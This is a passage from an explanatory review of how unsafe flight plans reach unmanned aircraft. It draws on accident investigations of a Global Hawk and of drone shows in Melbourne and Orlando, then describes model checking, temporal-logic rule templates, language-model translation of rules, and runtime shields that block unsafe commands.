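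When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with their earlier experiments on the same task, the fuller display improved overall accuracy, shortened decision times, lowered workload and increased trust. The average benefit is fairly well supported for students doing this task, but accuracy averaged over good and bad advice can improve even if people catch no more of the bad advice. In the first of the 2025 experiments, students rejected bad advice least often with the fuller display and most often with the basic one, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

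## Accidents and incidents in which a plan or command was unsafe

Accident investigations can trace how a bad plan reached a real aircraft and who had a chance to stop it, while experiments can measure how often people accept bad plans. Investigators have traced such plans for a military aircraft that ran off a runway in California and for drone shows in Melbourne and Orlando. In these cases, people prepared the plans beforehand and the aircraft carried them out, unlike the arrangement Humphrey and colleagues described in 2016, in which a planner worked out new routes during the flight.

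### A taxi speed of 155 knots

The Global Hawk is a large American reconnaissance aircraft that follows a stored mission plan. On 6 December 1999, one landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. It then accelerated, left the runway and ended in the desert with its nose in the sand.

*Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the Global Hawk test programme, describes what led to the accident. The crew ordered the aircraft home early because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay, which put it into a contingency plan. Heavy air traffic at Edwards then forced it to use a secondary contingency plan. The landing went well, but nobody had validated the taxi commands that followed, which made the aircraft speed up and turn right, as it would after take-off. The commanded taxi speed was 155 knots, according to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident,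 board says*.

The plan violated a simple safety property, that the aircraft never exceeds a safe speed while taxiing. The crew's order to return was reasonable. To foresee the result, they would have had to read a part of the plan that applied only if the aircraft returned early and could not use its first contingency plan.

The people who prepared and checked the plan had a better chance of finding the error, but they were overloaded. Planning one mission took weeks or months, and the Air Force planning system could not easily handle long flights with hundreds of waypoints. Test staff were working on five or more missions at once. According to *Innovative Development*, the accident report cited the slow planning process, the faster pace of testing and the shortage of trained people as contributing factors.

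This supports workload as a cause, but the overloaded people were preparing a flight rather than supervising one. Limiting the number of aircraft per operator would not have helped, because the programme never flew more than one Global Hawk at a time. The planners may also have been tired, but the cited factors concern workload and staffing.

### A command from another base

The same programme had lost a Global Hawk about eight months earlier, on 29 March 1999, because of a command from outside its crew. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada were preparing for an exercise and tested a flight-termination code, a signal used to end a flight deliberately. They did not know that a Global Hawk was flying over California. The aircraft received the signal and ended its flight as designed. The aircraft and its sensors were worth about $45 million.

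FlightGlobal reports that Air Force rules required staff to coordinate radio frequencies only within one training area, and that Nellis and Edwards were in separate areas. An aircraft at very high altitude can receive signals from much farther away than the rules allowed for.

Humphrey and colleagues mentioned corrupted messages as a source of unsafe commands, but in this crash an intact message reached the wrong aircraft. Even a rested, well-trained operator could not have prevented the crash at that point, because the system gave nobody a chance to disregard the command.

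Even so, people disagreed about who had made a mistake beforehand. According to the incident report, Ryan, the contractor running the tests, had not followed the notification procedures for a rescheduled flight. Some participants told RAND that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day.

A Global Hawk crash in 2017, by contrast, involved no unsafe plan or command. The crew switched off two of the four navigation units after take-off, which was standard procedure, and one of the remaining two began producing bad data less than an hour later, according to Air Force Times (2018). The aircraft did not detect the fault. It rolled almost upside down and dived until it broke up. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* also traces the crash to a navigation unit.

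### The Docklands drone show

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands for a light show, and 427 of them ended up in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructs the accident from interviews, flight data, security cameras and a recording of the control station's screen and sound.

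Before a show, the control station loads a flight path into each drone. After the pilot orders the launch, each drone follows timed waypoints, sometimes only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones have no sensors for avoiding one another, so they rely on keeping to their timed paths to avoid collisions. Staying within the manufacturer's wind limit of 8 metres per second was therefore a safety property, which the launch order violated.

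| Time | What happened | What the crew could have known about the wind |
|---|---|---|
| 17:54 | The crew prepared the show | A brief gust of 15 m/s at ground level, then 6 m/s |
| 18:17 | The pilot told the client that the show could go ahead | 7 m/s at ground level, with no measurement at show height |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot ordered the launch | Nothing new for 13 minutes |
| About 18:30:35 | 85 drones reported errors | The control station displayed 9.9 m/s |
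| 18:31:11 | The swarm set off for the show area | The displayed wind was above the limit and rose to 18.5 m/s within about 40 seconds |
| 18:31:48 | The pilot's order to hold position reached the swarm | The displayed wind was about twice the limit |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The station lost contact with almost 400 drones | |

For about 35 seconds before the swarm left the launch area, the station showed that the wind was too strong. The pilot later said they would probably have ended the show if they had seen this. But neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the station displayed the wind speed. A software update a few months earlier had added it to a corner of the screen, without an alarm. The company had given its pilots no formal training on the update, although at least one other pilot knew about the display.

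The investigators listed the crew's ignorance of the display as a contributing factor. This is the kind of incomplete understanding of the software that Humphrey and colleagues suggested, but it concerned the control station, and the crew were not wrong about where the software would send the drones.

The investigators also listed workload. A boat's mast stood in the way, so the pilot had to raise the whole show and move it sideways, which they had never done with this software. The pilot waited for a colleague to phone back and help, and was busy with the change for 18 of the last 30 minutes. The investigators estimated that someone familiar with the process could have finished in about five minutes. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, and the pilot took over some of the copilot's jobs, including dealing with the client and the support crew.

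The investigators concluded that this workload made the pilot's assessment of the wind less effective. The recording is stronger evidence for this than a pilot's later recollection would be. But nobody measured the workload, and a less busy pilot might have launched anyway.

One of the company's checklists included wind readings every five minutes during the last half hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity", so a busy pilot could skip them and still comply. The pilot said that the crew did not always consult this checklist. The company's wind plan included a better check, which was to send up a single drone to test conditions at show height. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau thought this would very probably have revealed the strong wind. However, neither of the crew's main checklists mentioned the drone check, and the pilot did not know it was in the current plan.

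Pressure to go ahead, another contributing factor, was missing from the 2016 list. The port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes and would not allow a later start. The client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot, who as chief remote pilot outranked the pilot in the company, repeatedly said conditions were suitable. The investigators thought pressure and workload together likely contributed to the decision to launch. They did not list fatigue among their seven contributing factors or the four other factors that increased risk.

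Once the swarm was in the strong wind, the pilot had few good options. The pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but their motors could not produce enough lift in that wind, and most sank into the water. An order to fly home would probably have caused many collisions. The pilot's first attempt to make the drones hold position had failed because no drones were selected, but this error delayed the order by only five seconds and did far less damage than the decision to launch.

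The pilot also broke the height limit deliberately, rather than by missing a safety property. Raising the show to clear the mast put its highest point at 126 metres, above the permitted 120. The pilot noticed this but went ahead after the colleague on the phone pointed out that there were taller buildings nearby. The plan also left only 47 to 54 metres between the drones' permitted area and a public jetty, when the rules required at least 70. The investigators concluded that neither breach contributed to the accident, though both increased the risk to bystanders.

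### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones collided soon after take-off at a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The company, Sky Elements, had planned to fly 500 drones.

WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local station's account of the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that someone had entered the wrong position for the show's flight plan. The centre point was about 5 metres from the intended location and the heading was about 7 degrees off, which brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

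A small error in heading can move a drone a long way, because the displacement grows with the drone's distance r from the point about which the plan turns. For a rotation by an angle θ:

displacement = 2r sin(θ/2)

If a drone is 100 metres from the centre of rotation, a 7-degree rotation moves it about 12 metres (2 × 100 × sin 3.5°). Sautenkov and colleagues' language model made a similar error when it rescaled the coordinates of every route. In both cases, the routes could look right relative to one another but be in the wrong place on the ground.

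The wrong centre point also caused the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths, and some crossed during take-off. The plan therefore broke two safety properties, that the drones stay apart and that they stay far enough from the audience.

The pilot's laptop also used an outdated margin for the show's geofence, a virtual boundary around the flight area. The laptop's margin was 5 metres, but Sky Elements had reduced it to 1 metre twelve days earlier. The drone that hit the boy reached 66 miles an hour before it broke through the geofence, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). At that speed, it would cover the extra 4 metres in about a seventh of a second, so moving the whole show 18 metres closer was probably the more serious error.

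The pilot could have found the wrong centre and heading before launch by comparing them with the drones' positions on the ground. But the crew spent the last minutes dealing with about five drones that would not accept their launch data, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew had all 500 drones on the network only about five minutes before the show, then restarted the whole fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed. The green status indicated that the drones were ready to fly, but not whether their flight paths were in the right place. The first visible sign of the error came at lift-off, when the layers of drones rose unevenly.

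The preliminary report also states that a file containing the final flight paths had never reached the drones. In its final report, the NTSB gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. This finding does not explain why the pilot made the error.

General inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since the pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years. He told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes" and one more run through his checklist would have made the difference. Soon after the accident, Sky Elements proposed allowing more time on site to reduce time pressure. His remark and the company's proposal suggest that he was rushed, which could have added to his workload, but they are weaker evidence than a finding by investigators. They don't indicate fatigue or a misunderstanding of how the software worked.

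The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2026) is investigating the loss of 89 drones during a show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026. It has not yet published findings on whether the plan, the pilot's commands, the weather or a technical fault was responsible.

### What people knew before the accident

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once we know it happened. At the time, the last wind reading at Docklands was below the limit, the crew expected the wind to ease, and the pilot knew of no show the company had ever cancelled because of wind. To someone who knows that 427 drones fell into the harbour, the same reading looks like an obvious warning.

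The recording shows that the pilot had a reason to doubt the launch before it happened. The pilot pointed out that all the readings came from ground level and that nobody had checked for gusts at show height.

A test squadron that worked on the Global Hawk said after the taxi accident that it had expected a breakdown in mission planning. The Orlando pilot also commented afterwards on what more time would have achieved. Both may be right, but knowing the outcome probably made the warning signs clearer to them.

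Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. The Orlando pilot let the show continue after losing control of 43 drones, because he judged that intervening could create more hazards. The remaining drones landed safely. That outcome could reflect good judgement or luck, and it doesn't show what would have happened if he had stopped the show.

The taxi speed was one number in a Global Hawk plan that could contain hundreds of waypoints. Investigators could tell from the damaged aircraft which part of the plan to examine, but the planners had no such evidence when they wrote it.

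### Operator error or a design fault

Press reports of the Air Force's finding on the taxi accident gave different causes. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, blamed a software glitch, while Aviation Week reported that someone had mistakenly commanded the speed. RAND cites a headline that gave the cause as faulty mission preparation. All three can be true, because a wrong speed got into the plan, the people checking the plan missed it, and the aircraft executed it. An organisation that accepts only one of these explanations may leave the other problems unfixed.

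Critics worry that a verdict of "operator error" stops an investigation too early. At Docklands, the pilot did launch despite doubts about the wind, but that verdict would leave out that the control station displayed the dangerous wind speed without drawing attention to it.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm, but did not conclude that its absence contributed to the accident. The investigators reasoned that an alarm would have helped this crew only if it had alerted them both to the display's existence and to the wind being over the limit, and they could not tell whether it would have done so. This seems too cautious, since a message reading "wind above limit" would have been enough even if the crew had never noticed the display. However, a pilot already looking at 85 error messages might have missed it.

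DroneDJ's *They skipped one checklist item, then 427 drones drowned* (2025) covers an accident at a drone show. The investigators' recommendations addressed the manufacturer's missing alarm and how the company taught its pilots about new software. The headline mentions only the skipped checklist item, so readers could easily conclude that a more careful pilot would have been enough to prevent the accident.

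After the Orlando accident, Sky Elements agreed with the NTSB's findings and admitted that its procedures "were not followed that night". It now uses two certified pilots for every show, has the settings independently verified, and locks the flight settings. These changes give a second person a chance to catch a misplaced centre point. They show that the company saw more to fix than one pilot's carelessness, though they do not prove that the old arrangement caused the accident.

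Design flaws do not fully explain every incident. The Docklands pilot knew that the show exceeded the height limit and launched it anyway. They would have learned nothing new from a better display, although software that blocked the plan from loading might have stopped them.

### Why accident surveys cannot give a rate

Williams (2004) and Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) surveyed human causes across many unmanned aircraft accidents. Such surveys can show which problems investigators report, but not how often operators miss an unsafe plan.

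These events are hard to classify because "human error" can cover a pilot who presses the wrong button, a planner who enters the wrong taxi speed and a supervisor who accepts a bad route. Even a careful survey depends on what investigators recorded. A researcher would count a pilot's failure to position the show from the Orlando probable cause, but could count workload, pressure, weather or poor knowledge of the software from the Docklands findings.

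A rate also requires the number of plans that aircraft flew, including those that caused no accident. Let N be the number of plans flown, p the share that were unsafe without the operator noticing, and h the share of those that ended in an accident. The expected number of accidents is:

A = N × p × h

Suppose a survey finds 10 such accidents and we somehow know that aircraft flew 100,000 plans. Operators may have missed an unsafe plan in 0.1% of flights, with one in ten of those ending in an accident, or in 1% of flights, with one in a hundred doing so. Both give 10 accidents, so we cannot tell from the survey how often operators missed an unsafe plan.

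Unsafe plans that end without damage may leave no record. If the air had been calm at Docklands, the drones could have flown above the show's height limit, landed after ten minutes and never appeared in an accident survey.

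## Checking a plan before flight

Someone reviewing a flight plan tends to follow the route the aircraft will probably take, while software can also search branches the aircraft will probably never use. The Global Hawk's taxi speed of 155 knots was in such a branch. A program could have found it before the flight if someone had entered a maximum taxi speed to check against.

### Two safe routes that end in a collision

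Model checking, which Rushby used to look for surprises in an autopilot, can also check everything a flight plan allows against stated rules. Humphrey and colleagues suggested in 2014 that operators of unmanned aircraft could use it on their mission plans. *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV* (2010) had already applied model checking to a search by several aircraft.

Suppose two aircraft fly at the same height between points labelled A to G. Aircraft 1 flies from A through B and C to D. Aircraft 2 takes a photograph at E, then flies through C and F to G. If the photograph is blurred, aircraft 2 stays at E for one more step to retake it. Neither route enters a restricted zone, so each is safe on its own.

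To check the two routes together, the software first needs the plan described as states and transitions. A state records where both aircraft are, such as (A, E) at the start, and a transition leads to a possible next state. Two transitions lead out of (A, E), because the photograph may or may not be blurred.

The software also needs the rule. In the notation of linear temporal logic, with p₁ and p₂ for the positions of the two aircraft, it is:

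□¬(p₁ = p₂)

The rule is that the aircraft must never be at the same point at the same step. The model checker follows every transition from the starting state and tests the rule in each state it reaches.

| Step | If the photograph is sharp | If the photograph is blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A, E) | (A, E) |
| 1 | (B, C) | (B, E) |
| 2 | (C, F) | (C, C), violation |
| 3 | (D, G) | |

The rule fails on the second path, and the model checker returns that path as a counterexample: (A, E), (B, E), (C, C). On a map, the operator would see only two lines crossing at C, which is harmless if the aircraft reach it at different times. A rehearsal in which the photograph is sharp would also reveal no problem.

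The counterexample shows the operator what to change. If aircraft 1 waits at A for one step, it reaches C at step 3, after aircraft 2 has left C on either path. The operator then has to run the check again, because the delay could cause another problem.

A model checker can also produce a plan. Humphrey and colleagues have it check the claim that no plan meets the requirements. If the claim is false, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a plan that meets them.

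### Too many states to search

The example has only a handful of states, but the number grows very quickly with each extra aircraft. Gu, Hunt and colleagues modelled drones delivering five parcels close to their base in *Successful Swarms*. The model had 1,070 states with one drone, 4.8 million with three and 12 billion with five. Adding parcels had far less effect. With one drone, going from five parcels to nine raised the number of states only to 1,550. Checking is therefore hardest when one operator has many aircraft, which is also when the operator has least time to check by eye.

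The choice of search method can matter just as much. Humphrey and colleagues used a model checker to find plans for four aircraft on a grid of 25 points, with rules to keep the aircraft apart. One method took 492 seconds and another took 0.28 seconds. On a similar mission without those rules, the first method was faster. Humphrey and colleagues say that, in their experience, operators reject poor plans and do not tolerate slow software.

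### Rules without the notation

Few operators can write temporal logic formulas such as □¬(p₁ = p₂), so the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory built a prototype interface called SPEC that lets them state rules in English. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes it. The operator builds a rule by dragging fixed English words and phrases into a sentence and clicking on the map to add a waypoint, a building or a restricted zone. SPEC converts the sentence into temporal logic. Other software turns the flight plans into states and transitions, and a model checker checks these against the rule.

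With SPEC, the operator both drew the routes and stated the rules for checking them. If the operator forgot the hospital while drawing a route, a rule about it could still catch the mistake. But if the operator forgot it both times, a route over the hospital would pass the check.

Six people tried SPEC on a convoy escort with three aircraft. Their comments were generally positive, but they wanted more feedback from the model checker and sometimes found the wording of the rules hard to understand. Hughes and colleagues recommended showing where and how a plan breaks a rule, and called for an experiment to test whether such tools help.

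Rothwell and Patzek (2019), in *An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning*, compared mission planning with and without a checking tool whose interface let people state objectives and constraints without learning temporal logic. With the tool, people planned more accurately but took longer, and their workload ratings did not differ.

This is the most direct evidence that checking software helps the people who plan these missions. But an overall gain in accuracy does not show how much came from catching broken safety rules, and similar workload ratings do not rule out a modest difference in effort. The extra time matters little on the evening before a flight, but it could matter a great deal to an operator who has to change a plan with three aircraft already in the air.

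### What templates can prevent

SPEC's rules come from templates, which are formulas with blanks for places, times or aircraft. Humphrey and colleagues list several for unmanned aircraft. In the formulas below, U means "until", so ¬q U p requires q to stay false until p is true.

| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never | □¬p | Never enter the hospital's zone |
| Not before | ¬q U p | Do not enter the corridor until clearance arrives |
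| Visit in order | ◇(p ∧ ◇(q ∧ ◇r)) | Visit 1, then 2, then 3, though an early visit to 2 is allowed |
| Visit in strict order | (¬q U p) ∧ (¬r U q) ∧ ◇r | Visit 1, 2 and 3, and never 2 before 1 or 3 before 2 |
| Never after | □(p → ○□¬q) | After visiting the bridge, never return to the river |

The two templates for visiting waypoints in order would have helped the operator in the earlier example whose formula allowed a visit to waypoint 2 before waypoint 1. With both on a menu, the operator can at least see that there is a choice. But the menu has to explain the difference in words operators understand, and explanations of this kind were one of SPEC's weak points.

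Templates also let a specialist correct a mistake once for everybody. For example, the collision rule in the first example misses the case where aircraft 1 flies from B to C while aircraft 2 flies from C to B. They are never at the same point at the same step, so the plan passes even though they meet head-on halfway. A specialist can add a rule against swapping places to the template, so operators who use it later don't need to know about the problem.

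A template cannot show the operator which rules a mission needs. Rozier (2016) uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to describe how the results of formal methods depend on their specifications.

### Can people tell whether the rules are good enough?

Before relying on a successful check, an operator should ask whether a plan could obey every listed rule and still do something unacceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people answer this kind of question. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which is related to linear temporal logic but can also express limits on quantities such as speed.

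Sixty-two people looked at starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

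They were right 45% of the time on average. Half the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they wrongly judged them valid more often than not, and the effect was large (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An operator could make the same mistake with two rules that require the aircraft to reach the bridge by 14:00 and stay out of the hospital's zone. The obvious route obeys both and looks fine, so the operator approves the rules without noticing that they also permit a route over a prison.

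Participants received the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the notation was not the main obstacle. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident even when they were wrong, although participants with greater familiarity tended to score somewhat better. An interface like SPEC's can therefore make rules much easier to enter without making it easier to see what the rules fail to rule out.

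Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real operations. The participants were new to the task, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. They also judged rules that somebody else had written, while an operator may have to write the rules, which could be harder. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Greenman and others in which people trained in temporal logic made many mistakes when turning English into formulas, but tended to do well when turning formulas into English.

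The remedies Siu and colleagues propose include asking people to choose the valid set of rules from several, instead of approving a single set, and showing example plans beside the rules. A checking tool could provide such an example by drawing an odd route that the rules allow. Seeing a line cross the prison is much easier for an operator than having to imagine it.

### Who should write the rules

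Operators should not have to write every rule in the hour before a mission. Many rules, such as separation between aircraft, battery reserves and permanent no-fly zones, are the same on every flight, so specialists can write them in advance and test them on deliberately bad plans. If a route straight through a no-fly zone passes the check, the rule is wrong or the zone is missing from the model.

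The operator is better placed to add rules specific to the day, for example that the convoy must cross the river first. A second person could then look for plans that the combined rules wrongly allow. Siu and colleagues suspect that experience in auditing or quality assurance, where people look for ways to break rules, may help more with this than experience in writing rules.

Software can also collect rules from documents. Gluck, Ziegler and Nolan describe Metis, an Air Force system in which one program extracts constraints from planning guidance and another checks plans against them. In early comparisons, the content Metis generated was often, but not always, comparable to human-written content. If the program overlooks a constraint, the plan won't be checked against it, just as if an operator had forgotten it, so someone still has to compare the extracted constraints with the documents.

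### Translating plain language

An operator might prefer to type the rules as ordinary sentences. Language models now turn such sentences into temporal logic, but a formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. Take the instruction "Watch the bridge, then stay away from the hospital." A literal translation is:

◇(bridge ∧ □¬hospital)

This requires the aircraft to avoid the hospital's zone only from some visit to the bridge onwards. A route that crosses the zone on the way to the bridge would pass the check, although the operator probably wanted the aircraft to stay out for the whole flight.

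The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models produce grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but get the meaning right much less often. In tests of a tool called NL2Spec, 44.4% of translations were correct when the software worked alone and 86.1% when a person helped resolve ambiguities. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. According to the survey, these figures should not be compared with those for NL2Spec because the tests were different.

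In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models translated most requirements almost perfectly but kept failing on a few. They did best when a sentence had a clear structure, such as "if this happens, do that", and all of them correctly translated one such requirement that people had rated as hard. Operators could therefore reduce errors by writing in fixed sentence patterns, although this would be close to using templates.

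Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use templates inside the translator. A small model answers fixed questions about the sentence, such as whether it names a place to avoid and which place that is. Ordinary software then assembles the formula from the answers, so the formula is always grammatical. On instructions for a mining rover, the system made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model the researchers had trained for the task. It is small enough to run on board a robot, but by design it never asks the user what a sentence meant. The NL2Spec results suggest that asking can be very valuable.

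Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, translate instructions for a drone into a signal temporal logic formula and then compute a route. If no route satisfies the whole formula, a language model chooses which requirement to loosen, for instance by extending a deadline, but the system never loosens a safety constraint. The route may not enter a no-fly zone on the system's map at any step. A zone mentioned only in the operator's instructions has the same protection only if the translation includes it and treats it as a safety constraint.

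### Model errors and changes in flight

A check tests a model of the flight, and the real aircraft may behave differently. In SPEC's model, aircraft turn instantly. A real aircraft flying at 90 km/h with a 30-degree bank has a turning radius of about 110 metres. If it starts a right-angle turn at a waypoint, it travels about 110 metres past that point before it finishes turning. With a restricted zone 80 metres beyond the waypoint, the plan would pass the check but the aircraft would enter the zone.

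Signal temporal logic offers some protection, because it can measure how narrowly a plan obeys a rule. Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 50 metres from a zone's straight northern edge, and its planned distances at four steps are 120, 80, 55 and 90 metres. The margin for the whole flight is the smallest of the four:

min(120 − 50, 80 − 50, 55 − 50, 90 − 50) = 5 metres

An ordinary check shows only that the plan obeys the rule. The operator can see from the margin that a gust could push the aircraft too close.

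Changes during the flight are a bigger problem for checks made beforehand. If a headwind leads the planner to swap two aircraft between the bridge and the river, the check no longer applies, because neither aircraft is flying the route that was checked. The model can include only changes that someone anticipated, such as the blurred photograph in the first example.

The alternative is to check again during flight. Gu and colleagues kept this fast by simulating many random flights instead of searching every state. Their estimates took at most a second and stayed within 2% of the exact answer. An operator could, for example, estimate how adding a drone would change the chance of completing all the deliveries.

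An estimate like this is better for judging whether a plan will probably succeed than for checking a rule that the aircraft must never break. If 1,000 simulated flights contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the most important rules, an operator can instead rely on a shield, which checks each command just before the aircraft carries it out.

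## Blocking unsafe commands during flight

A shield is a program that checks each command during the flight and replaces or withholds any that would break a stated safety property. Bloem and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for computer hardware, and Humphrey and colleagues applied it to an unmanned aircraft a year later. Researchers now also use shields in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews that work.

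### Correctness and minimum deviation

A shield has to meet two requirements. Correctness means that the commands reaching the autopilot obey every stated safety property, whatever the operator and planner send. Minimum deviation means that the shield changes a command only if a violation would otherwise become unavoidable.

Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. A program that never lets the aircraft take off will keep it out of every restricted zone. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, a "transparent" shield that never interferes and so lets every unsafe command through.

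Correctness has to hold for any operator and any planner, so engineers can build the shield without examining the planner. This is useful if a supplier keeps the planner's code secret, or if the planner is a language model that nobody can fully analyse. Minimum deviation matters because the planner is also designed to meet goals that the shield doesn't account for, such as saving fuel, and any unnecessary change could interfere with those goals.

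### Working out which commands to block

To build a shield, software first combines the rules into one safety automaton. It then computes the winning region, the states from which the aircraft can still obey every rule whatever the environment does. The usual method starts with every state except the errors and removes states in rounds:

W₀ = all states except errors

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ from which, whatever the environment does next, at least one waypoint leads to a state in Wᵢ

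When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the winning region.

In the earlier low-battery example, the operator's third waypoint left the aircraft nine steps from the landing site with seven steps left to get there. The error states are those in which the aircraft has no steps left and has not arrived. An aircraft two or more steps away with one step left cannot avoid an error, so the first round removes those states. The second round removes states three or more steps away with two steps left, and the seventh removes the state in the example. The shield therefore blocks the third waypoint seven steps before the violation would occur. It would also keep the aircraft from flying eleven steps from the landing site, because the battery warning could come on there.

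When the shield rejects a command, several safe replacements are often available. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights at a crossing of two roads. The lights must never both be green, and both must turn red before the green switches from one road to the other. A faulty controller turns both green at step 2.

| Step | Controller's command | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|---|
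| 1 | Both red | Both red | Both red |
| 2 | Both green | Second road green | Both red |
| 3 | First road green | Both red | First road green |
| 4 | First road green | First road green | First road green |

Both shields keep the crossing safe, but shield A also has to change a correct command at step 3, because its first correction gave the green light to the wrong road. The faulty command doesn't show which road the controller meant to favour, so the synthesis software tracks every state that a correct command could have led to. It then solves a second game to find the corrections that let the shield return, in the fewest steps, to passing commands on unchanged.

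### When the planner loses track of the aircraft

A shield is k-stabilizing if it changes commands for at most k consecutive steps after each wrong command. At the crossing, shield B is 1-stabilizing. For the surveillance aircraft, Humphrey and colleagues found that no k-stabilizing shield exists for any k.

They continue the loiter example to show why. The aircraft has spent two steps in the restricted zone when the planner commands it to loiter at location 12. The shield sends it to location 15 instead, but the planner continues as if the aircraft were still at 12.

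| Step | Planner's order | Position the planner assumes | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly to 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | Fly to 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Loiter at 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | Fly to 13 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | Fly to 12 | 12 | 15 |

At step 4 the operator wants the aircraft at location 13. The planner orders it to fly there directly, which would be possible from 12 but not from 15, so the shield sends it to 14 on the way. Before it reaches 13, the operator wants it back at 12, and the shield returns it to 15. If the operator keeps alternating between 13 and 12, the aircraft keeps alternating between 14 and 15. The operator could continue for longer than any limit k a designer chooses. A single bad order can therefore cause a mismatch that never ends, even though the aircraft stays safe.

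Humphrey and colleagues' solution is the admissible shield. When the shield can guarantee recovery within a fixed number of steps, it recovers in as few steps as possible. When it can't guarantee this, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the operator and planner happen to cooperate. For example, suppose the aircraft is at 14 while the planner assumes it is at 13. If the operator now orders it to loiter at 13, the aircraft can catch up in one step, and the shield can stop changing commands.

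On the 15-location map, recovery with this kind of cooperation takes five to seven steps, depending on the rules. That would be five to seven minutes with the 60-second steps used in the 2014 planning model by Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu. The operator does not have to cooperate deliberately, but may prolong the mismatch unintentionally. An operator who sees the aircraft in an unexpected place is likely to send it new orders, and each order gives the planner's imaginary aircraft another move to make.

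Admissible shields also handle further mistakes during recovery. The design of the original k-stabilizing shields assumed there would be none. If a second mistake occurred, they kept enforcing the rules but stopped minimizing changes.

A simpler remedy for the mismatch would be for the planner to start each new route from the position that the aircraft already reports to the ground station. The new route would then have started from 15, where the aircraft was. However, this would require changing the planner, and part of the appeal of a shield is that it can be added without doing so.

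### Offering only safe waypoints

In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues proposed moving the shield in front of the operator. Their preemptive shield removes unsafe waypoints from the menu before the operator chooses. If q is the current state of the automaton, x the latest input (such as a battery warning) and W the winning region, the menu contains:

{a : δ(q, x, a) ∈ W}

Here δ(q, x, a) is the state that follows if the operator chooses waypoint a.

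In one simulation, the aircraft is at location 11 and has used up its two steps in the restricted zone. It could fly to 3, 10 or 12, or stay at 11. The shield removes 11 and 12, which are in the zone, and leaves 3 and 10. The operator cannot order the aircraft to loiter in the zone, so the shield never has to send it somewhere the operator did not choose.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) argues that such a menu always contains at least one option, because every state in the winning region has a move that keeps the aircraft there. The argument holds only while the flight matches the model. If a headwind leaves the aircraft too far from home with a low battery, it may be outside the winning region, and the menu could be empty.

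The preemptive shield also changes the operator's job. In the 2016 paper, the operator gives a high-level command and the planner chooses the waypoints. In the 2017 case study, the operator picks each waypoint, which brings back much of the work that planners are meant to remove. A designer could give the menu to the planner instead, but the planner's choice could still surprise the operator.

The two positions also catch different errors. A shield just before the autopilot can correct a waypoint that the planner got wrong or that translation software corrupted, but a menu offered to the operator cannot correct a message that goes wrong after the operator has made a good choice.

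A shield placed before the autopilot could also help researchers, because its log would include every unsafe command it stopped, even those that would not have led to an accident. A preemptive shield leaves no such record. *Towards Responsible AI* counts a preemptive shield as interfering whenever the agent would otherwise have chosen something outside the menu of permitted options, but the log contains only the permitted waypoint that the operator picked instead.

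### Explaining a blocked waypoint

An operator may not understand why location 12 has disappeared from the menu, so Könighofer and colleagues' explanatory shield displays the rules responsible. It searches for an unsafe core, a set of rules that together are enough to make the waypoint unsafe, but would not be if any one were removed. For location 12, the core is the restricted-zone rule. For a location with no direct connection to 11, it could be the connected-waypoints rule.

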